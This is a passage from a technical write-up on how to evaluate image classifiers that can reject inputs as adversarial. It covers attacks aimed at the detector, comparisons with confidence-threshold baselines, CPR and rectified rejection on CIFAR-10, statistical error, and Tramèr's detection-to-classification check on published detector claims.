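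A larger weakness of the evaluation is that the paper describes no test attack aimed at the entropy score. Sournac and colleagues ran AutoAttack and two versions of PGD, all of which are designed to change the label. We can use the AUGRC formula to check how much this omission matters. With basic augmentation, EV-AT has a clean accuracy of 88.16% and an AUGRC of 2.20%, which implies an AUROC of about 0.86 for detecting its own errors. Under AutoAttack, the figures are 55.38% and 10.70%, which imply an AUROC of about 0.97. The rejection rule therefore separates wrong answers from right ones better under attack than on clean images, whereas an attack designed to evade the rule should make the separation worse.

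They argue that the improvement is probably not due to weak attacks, because it persists with AutoAttack and with more PGD steps. More steps help an attack that stops too early, but not one that ignores the detector. EV-AT may still be better than the other methods against an attack aimed at entropy. An evaluator could test this by searching for low-entropy wrong answers, one class at a time.

Their results at a fixed risk also show why the area under a curve is not enough. IKL-AT, a competing method, had an accuracy of 55.38% under AutoAttack when combined with an augmentation method called AugMix, and its AUGRC implies an AUROC of about 0.91. With 5% of its answers wrong, it could accept only 23% of the attacked images, whereas an ideal ranking would let it accept 58%.

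### Fixing coverage on attacked inputs

It makes sense to include coverage on attacked inputs in a training goal because limiting rejections of clean inputs does not by itself prevent forced rejections, as CCAT's results on MNIST showed. A system that has to keep answering under attack can't rely on rejecting every altered image.

Setting the threshold to reach a fixed coverage under attack works badly in an evaluation, because an operator can't tell which inputs are under attack and the coverage depends on the attacker's goal. When the invented system's threshold rejects 5% of clean inputs, coverage under attack can be 98%, or 49% if the attacker forces as many rejections as possible. To bring coverage from 49% back to 90%, the operator would have to loosen the threshold and let more wrong answers through. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies attacks on a model's confidence itself, and an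 attacker with that aim could change coverage substantially without changing any predicted label.

Two defences compared at 90% coverage on attacked inputs may reject very different shares of clean images, which the plot doesn't show. The coverage at 5% risk that Sournac and colleagues report has a similar problem, since finding the threshold requires attacked images with known labels. It is a fair way to compare how well methods rank their errors under one attack, but no operator could set a threshold that way in advance. An evaluator can keep the benefits of both measures by fixing each threshold on clean images and reporting the resulting coverage under each attack.

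## Comparing the result with baselines and checking that it is plausible

The invented system's 62% robust accuracy with detection doesn't show how much its detector contributes. If the evaluator removes the detector and attacks the classifier alone, the 420 images that are correct under every perturbation will stay correct, and the 360 that an attacker can turn into accepted errors will still fail. The other 220 may pass or fail, because each rejected copy now gets a label that may be right or wrong. The classifier's own robust accuracy is therefore between 42% and 64%. If it is 42%, the detector has added 20 points, but if it is 64%, the detector has lowered the score by 2 points.

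### The baseline that a detector has to beat

In a harder test, the evaluator keeps the classifier but replaces the detector with a plain confidence threshold, set to reject the same share of clean inputs. The evaluator then attacks this new system within the same ε. A threshold needs no extra training and almost no computation, so a more elaborate detector is worth using only if it does better.

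The classifier in this baseline should be adversarially trained. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2022), Pang, Zhang and colleagues ran a ten-step PGD attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and reduced its accuracy to 0.22%. Adding a confidence threshold that rejected at most 5% of the correct answers didn't help, as accuracy among the accepted images was 0.18%. On an adversarially trained network, a threshold with the same limit raised accuracy from 53.58% to 57.23%.

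Adversarial training has also improved, so an old or small network makes a weak baseline. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of adversarially trained classifiers. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, the average robust accuracy of 98 models was 53.44%. The most robust model reached 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. None of these figures involves rejection. If the invented test set came from CIFAR-10 with this budget, its 62% would be well below the best model's 75.28%.

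The evaluator needs to compare the full system with the same network without the detector, to isolate the detector's effect, and with the best published classifier, to see whether the whole system is competitive.

### Seven methods on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues compared seven ways of rejecting inputs, attacking each with AutoAttack and with searches written for its rejection rule. Two put a confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network, one using the standard training method and the other TRADES. Two more used the same kinds of network with CPR, which rejects an input if a short search near it finds a different label. The others were CCAT, rectified rejection and RCD (robust classification with detection), a method by Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter that gives the network an extra class for rejected inputs.

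The table also includes the two networks without rejection. The third column is the product of the published coverage and the accuracy on accepted images.

| Method | Clean images rejected | Clean images accepted and correct | Robust error with detection, ε = 8/255 | Robust error with detection, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 84.8% | 0.524 | 0.892 |
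| TRADES, no rejection | 0% | 82.1% | 0.513 | 0.848 |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 13.0% | 78.8% | 0.500 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 9.6% | 78.3% | 0.500 | 0.849 |
| Rectified rejection | 12.1% | 78.6% | 0.512 | 0.887 |
| RCD | 2.1% | 86.3% | 0.533 | 0.905 |
| CCAT | 9.1% | 84.7% | 0.723 | 0.912 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 9.6% | 80.5% | 0.433 | 0.829 |
| TRADES, CPR | 9.6% | 78.0% | 0.429 | 0.781 |

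At 8/255, the confidence threshold lowered the error by only 2.4 points for standard adversarial training and 1.3 for TRADES. Even so, CCAT, RCD and rectified rejection all did worse than the thresholds. CCAT and RCD did worse than either network with no rejection at all. (RCD's inventors designed it for provable robustness, and Chen and colleagues replaced the provable part of its training with PGD, so its result here may not reflect the original method.)

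At 16/255, every method had an error above 0.78, and the thresholds made almost no difference. How much a threshold helps also depends on the data. With standard adversarial training, adding a threshold raised robust accuracy with detection by 6.9 points on MNIST at ε = 0.3, but by only 1.0 point on SVHN at 8/255.

The clean rejection rates in the table range from 2.1% to 13.0%, although Chen and colleagues aimed to reject 5% of correctly classified images with every adjustable threshold. Part of the spread comes from misclassified images, which the 5% target doesn't cover. But the threshold on standard adversarial training also rejected about 7% of correctly classified images, so this row is not perfectly comparable with CPR.

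The two rejection rules on TRADES can be compared more directly because they reject almost the same share of clean images (9.59% and 9.57%) and accept and correctly classify nearly the same share. CPR's error is 7.1 points lower.

To achieve that improvement, CPR needs ten forward and backward passes through the network for its search and two forward passes for the labels, whereas a threshold needs a single forward pass. CPR also makes it easier for an attacker to force rejections. Adding CPR to the TRADES network lowered its standard robust accuracy from 48.7% to 45.9% or less. CPR is therefore a poor choice where a missing answer does as much harm as a wrong one.

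CCAT rejects tiny perturbations even more readily on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. When Chen and colleagues also counted rejections within a twentieth of the 8/255 budget as failures, CCAT's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.723 to 1.000. Those perturbations change each colour value by at most 0.4 on the 0–255 scale, so saving the image with whole-number values would remove them.

### Rectified rejection

Rectified rejection is a useful test of the threshold baseline because Pang and colleagues, who designed it, and Chen and colleagues reached different conclusions about it. The method starts from the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, which would make an excellent rejection rule but can't be calculated without the correct label. In Pang and colleagues' first experiment, rejecting by this probability instead of ordinary confidence raised accuracy among accepted attacked images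 from 57.23% to 88.75%.

Pang and colleagues therefore train a small extra network to estimate it. The extra network shares most of its layers with the classifier and outputs a number $A(x)$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the classifier's confidence:

$$R(x) = \text{conf}(x)\,A(x), \qquad A^*(x) = \frac{p_y(x)}{\text{conf}(x)}$$

Here $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the true class, and $A^*$ is the ideal value of $A$. Suppose the classifier sees a picture of a cat and gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "cat" 0.2. The ideal multiplier is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, which lowers the score to 0.2. If the picture shows a dog, the ideal multiplier is 1 and the score stays at 0.7. A plain confidence threshold can't separate these two cases because the confidence is 0.7 in both.

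The estimate doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that $A$ is within $\xi/2$ of its ideal value and that the system first rejects every input whose confidence is not above $1/(2-\xi)$. For a correct answer the ideal multiplier is 1, and for a wrong one the true class has a probability of at most $1 - \text{conf}(x)$. This gives

$$\text{correct: } R(x) \ge \text{conf}(x)\left(1 - \tfrac{\xi}{2}\right) > \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{wrong: } R(x) \le 1 - \text{conf}(x)\left(1 - \tfrac{\xi}{2}\right) < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

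With $\xi = 0.2$, for example, a confidence threshold of about 0.56 followed by a threshold of one half on $R$ would separate right from wrong answers exactly. This holds only if $A$ is accurate on the attacked input. Nobody can check that without the true label, and an attacker can look for inputs on which $A$ is inaccurate.

Pang and colleagues mostly tested $R$ alone as the rejection score. Under PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts at ε = 8/255, the accuracy among accepted images was 58.21% for rectified rejection and 57.30% for plain confidence, both with standard adversarial training. With TRADES, the figures were 58.52% and 57.62%. These figures can't be compared directly with the robust errors in the seven-method table, because the attacks were designed only to change the label and this accuracy excludes rejected images.

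One of their results shows how misleading that combination can be. Under AutoAttack, a network trained with rectified rejection had 48.62% accuracy without rejection, but 84.32% accuracy on the images it accepted. A threshold that rejected 5% of the correct answers also rejected about 83% of the wrong ones. As in the tests of EV-AT, AutoAttack did not target the rejection rule.

They also attacked the classifier and the rejection score together, using five combined losses with 500 steps and ten restarts, and report that rectified rejection still beat the baselines. In another test, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would both change the label and raise $R$ above its median on the training set. The average ℓ2 length was 3.28, compared with 0.87 for changing the label alone. However, a threshold at the median would reject about half of the training images, so evading a practical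 threshold should take a smaller perturbation.

Chen and colleagues attacked rectified rejection one wrong class at a time, raising the product of $A$ and that class's probability. They measured an error of 0.512, compared with 0.500 for the plain threshold. This competing group therefore found a disadvantage of about one percentage point, where the designers of rectified rejection had found an advantage of about the same size. Differences this small could be due to chance.

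### How much of a difference is chance

The standard-error formula for clean rejection rates also applies to robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 images per dataset. At a robust accuracy of 50%, this gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 3 points either way. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the interval would be about 1 point either way.

CPR and the threshold were tested on the same 1,000 images, which removes much of the noise from the difference between their scores. An image on which both systems fail, or both succeed, has no effect on that difference. If each system had been tested on its own random sample, the error on the difference would be larger than the error on either score, and the 7.1-point gap between them on TRADES would be uncertain by 4.4 points in either direction.

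Of the $n$ images attacked, let $b$ be the number on which only the first system fails, and $c$ the number on which only the second fails. The difference between their robust errors and its standard error are

$$\frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If 91 images defeated only the threshold and 20 defeated only CPR, the difference would still be 7.1 points, but its 95% interval would narrow to 2.0 points either way. If the counts for rectified rejection and the threshold on standard adversarial training were 36 and 24, the difference of 1.2 points would have an interval of 1.5 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance.

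With the same rate of disagreement, about 1,600 shared images would be enough for the 95% interval around a difference of 1.2 points to just exclude zero. Separate samples would need about 13,300 images each, more than the whole CIFAR-10 test set. A paper should therefore publish the result for each image, or at least $b$ and $c$ for its main comparisons.

Using the same test subset for every classifier is fine for comparing them with each other, but it doesn't help when comparing them with figures from elsewhere. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) evaluates all its classifiers on one fixed quarter of the test set, with a reduced set of attacks, and gets accuracies about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench. A reader who compared one of its figures with a leaderboard entry could mistake that measurement error for an improvement.

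Retraining the same network also changes the result a little. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), four training runs of a ResNet-18 without rejection had an average robust accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack on the full test set, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. This variation is small compared with the sampling error on 1,000 images, but it matters more for differences of less than a point on the full set. Chen and colleagues ran each of their experiments only once.

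These calculations don't account for the possibility that an attack was weak. Unlike an attack on a confidence threshold, an attack on CPR has to work around a search with no exact gradient. If the attack on CPR missed a larger share of the accepted errors than the attack on the threshold did, CPR's advantage is smaller than it looks, and testing more images won't reveal this.

### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

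Tramèr proved that any system with a reject option that is robust at ε can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is at least as robust at ε/2. Researchers can therefore check a claim about detection independently by comparing it with the much better tested results for ordinary classifiers.

Suppose the attacker moves a clean image $x$ by at most ε/2, to $\hat{x}$. The new classifier first runs the original system on $\hat{x}$ and returns the system's label if there is one. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for an input $x'$ that the system accepts, and returns the label of $x'$. If the search finds nothing, the classifier guesses a label.

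For an image on which the original system is robust, this always gives the right answer. The search can't come up empty, because the clean image is within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it. Any other input it finds is also close enough to the clean image:

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

By assumption, the system gives the correct label to everything it accepts within ε of $x$, so the label of $x'$ is correct. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

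The converse of the theorem also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a system can reject any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker would then need a point where the classifier gives the same wrong label to everything within ε/2. If that point is within ε of the clean image, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier would mislabel the midpoint and could not have been robust at ε/2 on that image.

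CPR is an approximate version of this second construction with a smaller search radius. The TRADES network was 48.7% robust at 8/255, so a perfect search with a radius of 8/255 would give a robust accuracy with detection of about 48.7% at 16/255. CPR, with a radius of 1.4/255, reached 21.9%. However, with the larger radius, the system would accept and correctly classify only about 48.7% of clean images, compared with CPR's 78.0%.

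Published results with mathematical guarantees fit the relation closely. Tramèr cites a classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a provable robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The detection method by Sheikholeslami and colleagues has a provable robust accuracy of 37% at twice that budget, 8/255. When both budgets are doubled, the classifier reaches 33% at 8/255 and the detection method 32% at 16/255.

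### Using the theorem to test published claims

To apply the check, the evaluator asks whether the robust accuracy with detection at ε would be believable as an ordinary robust accuracy at ε/2. On CIFAR-10, CPR's claim of 57.1% at ε = 8/255 implies a classifier with 57.1% at 4/255. This is plausible, since the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% at 4/255. On MNIST, CPR's 90.4% at ε = 0.4 implies 90.4% at 0.2, which is also plausible because Chen and colleagues' TRADES network reached 89.3% at the larger budget of 0.3 without rejecting any inputs.

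Many papers give only separate error rates for the detector and the classifier. An image can fail in three ways. The classifier may mislabel it when clean, the detector may reject it when clean, or an attacked copy may get past the detector. Adding the three rates therefore gives an upper limit on the robust error:

$$\text{robust error with detection} \le \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{clean error}$$

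FPR is the share of clean images that the detector rejects, and FNR is the share of attacked images that it misses, both at the same threshold. The limit is loose because one image can count more than once. In the invented system, the classifier mislabels 80 clean images, the detector rejects 50, and an attacker can cause an accepted error on 360. Adding these gives an upper limit of 49% on the error, while the true error is 38%. A paper that reports only an AUROC can't be used to calculate this limit, because the AUROC doesn't determine either rate at any one threshold.

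In 2021, Raghuram and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector with a clean error of 5%, an FNR of at most 19% and an FPR of at most 20% against attacks with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 4.0. These rates add up to at most 44%, which implies a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%. The theorem would then imply that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy exists for perturbations of up to 2.0, but the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%. Raghuram and colleagues had used an adaptive attack, but it was probably far from the worst case.

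Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best then known. One ImageNet detector implied a robust accuracy of at least 7% when the best known was 5%, which is hardly suspicious, but several others implied more than twice the best known figure.

Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so Bunzel's survey can be used to update some of the CIFAR-10 comparisons. The best classifier in the survey has 75.28% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. No classifier in the survey can exceed that at a larger budget, and the best one must reach at least that at any smaller budget. None can exceed 95.23% at any budget, because that is the highest clean accuracy among the 98 models. The survey appeared in July 2026, but its newest models for this setting date from 2024.

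The table includes the detectors by Roth and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues, which earlier retests broke or weakened, and the generative classifier by Li and colleagues. It also includes detectors by Ma and Liu (2019), Lee and colleagues (2018) and Miller and colleagues (2019).

| Detector | Norm and ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 in 2021 | Best classifier at ε/2 in the 2026 survey |
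|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | ℓ∞, 4/255 | At least 96% | 85% | At most 95.2% |
| Roth and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% | At least 75.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | ℓ∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% | At most 75.3% |
| Li and colleagues | ℓ∞, 26/255 | At least 80% | 44% | At most 75.3% |
| Yin and colleagues | ℓ2, 1.7 | At least 90% | 66% | No figure |
| Miller and colleagues | ℓ2, 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% | No figure |
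| Raghuram and colleagues | ℓ2, 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% | No figure |

Even with very generous limits, the claims by Ma and Liu, Lee and colleagues, and Li and colleagues are still higher than anything in the survey. The 75.3% limit for Li and colleagues is for 8/255, while the implied classifier has to work at 13/255. As an indication of how much that matters, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the robust accuracy of a small network design fell from 46.95% at 8/255 to 33.30% at 12/255.

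The ℓ2 rows are harder to update because RobustBench uses a budget of only 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The 20 classifiers listed there average 76.36% accuracy at that budget. Miller and colleagues' claim implies about the same accuracy at 1.45, nearly three times the budget, so it remains doubtful. Some of the ImageNet gaps may have closed, because classifiers have improved considerably since Tramèr's comparison. In that comparison, the claim for one detector implied an accuracy of at least 67%, while the best classifier had 54%.

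### What a failed or passed check means

A failed check doesn't prove that a claim is false. The implied classifier has to search a high-dimensional region for an accepted input, so it may take far too long to run, and a slow classifier might in principle be more robust than any fast one. Tramèr doubts that this explains the published results. The construction adds only computation when classifying an image, whereas evidence at the time suggested that the main obstacle to robustness was too little training data. On CIFAR-10, for instance, adversarial training could already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images.

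Computation now seems a less unlikely source of robustness than it did in 2022. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and reports that more training computation and better synthetic data both help, though this doesn't show that a slow search at test time would help as well. Better data also affects which baseline is fair. A detector trained only on the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images should be compared with classifiers trained on the same images, because comparing it with the best classifier of any kind makes the check too lenient.

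Designers who tested only fixed attacks could object that they never claimed robustness against every perturbation. If so, their measured rates may be correct, and the check shows only that readers should not treat the rates as worst-case figures.

Passing the check is even weaker evidence. The detector by Roth and colleagues passed, with a reported robustness of 66% against a comparison figure of 79%, but a later retest got every attacked image past it. An evaluation can therefore overstate robustness by 66 points and still produce a plausible result.

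The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms do. It doesn't directly cover adversarial patches, where the attacker can change a small block of pixels however they like. If the size of a change is the size of the smallest block that contains it, two small changes in opposite corners of an image can combine into one that needs a block covering nearly the whole image.

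### Comparing ε with the distance between classes

Some claims fail a simpler check that needs only the clean images. If a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5 are closer together than ε, the attacker can turn either into the other. The system can then be robust on at most one of them, as with the two points in the CCAT example, however good its detector is.

Raghuram and colleagues tested an MNIST detector against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 8.9 and reported a false negative rate of at most 5% at a false positive rate of at most 20%. According to Tramèr, 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class. An attacker allowed perturbations this large could replace most digits with clean images of other digits, which the detector can't reject without rejecting clean inputs.

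The evaluator can compute the distance from each test image to its nearest neighbour in another class and compare it with ε. A classifier without a reject option faces a stricter limit, because if two images of different classes are within 2ε of each other, the attacker can move either one to the midpoint, where a single label can't be right for both. A system with a reject option can avoid this error by rejecting the midpoint. This is the same factor of two as in the theorem.

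A budget can also be too large for some images even if it is too small to turn them into another class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, people also failed to classify many of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that the paper's best model got wrong. A robust accuracy near 100% at this budget is therefore suspicious for a classifier that always answers. A system with a reject option could reasonably score higher, since rejecting an image that people can't recognise is the right response.

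### The figures to report

A complete report on a classifier with a reject option contains the following, with the invented system's values where it has them:

- The norm and ε, the number of images attacked (1,000), the rule for choosing them, and the distances from them to the nearest images of another class.
- The target clean rejection rate, the number of held-out images used to set the threshold, and the measured rate with its denominator (5.0% of all clean images, or 4.3% of those that the classifier gets right).
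- Clean accuracy without the detector (92.0%) and with rejections counted as errors (88.0%).
- The accepted-error rate (36%), the robust error with detection (38%) and the standard robust error (58%), each with its sampling error (about 3 points either way).
- Coverage under attack and what the attacker was trying to do (98% when causing as many accepted errors as possible, 49% when forcing as many rejections as possible).
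- Robust accuracy with detection at other clean rejection rates, with a new attack at each threshold (55% at a rate of 1%, 61% at 10% and 58% at 20%).
- The loss, steps, step sizes and restarts of every attack, its separate result, and the combined result when an image fails if any attack succeeds.
- The same classifier's robust accuracy with no detector, and with a plain confidence threshold at the same clean rejection rate, together with the number of images on which only one of the systems fails.
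- The rejection rate on corrupted images and on clean images from another source.
- The robust accuracy that the result implies for an ordinary classifier at ε/2 (62%), beside the best published figure for that budget.
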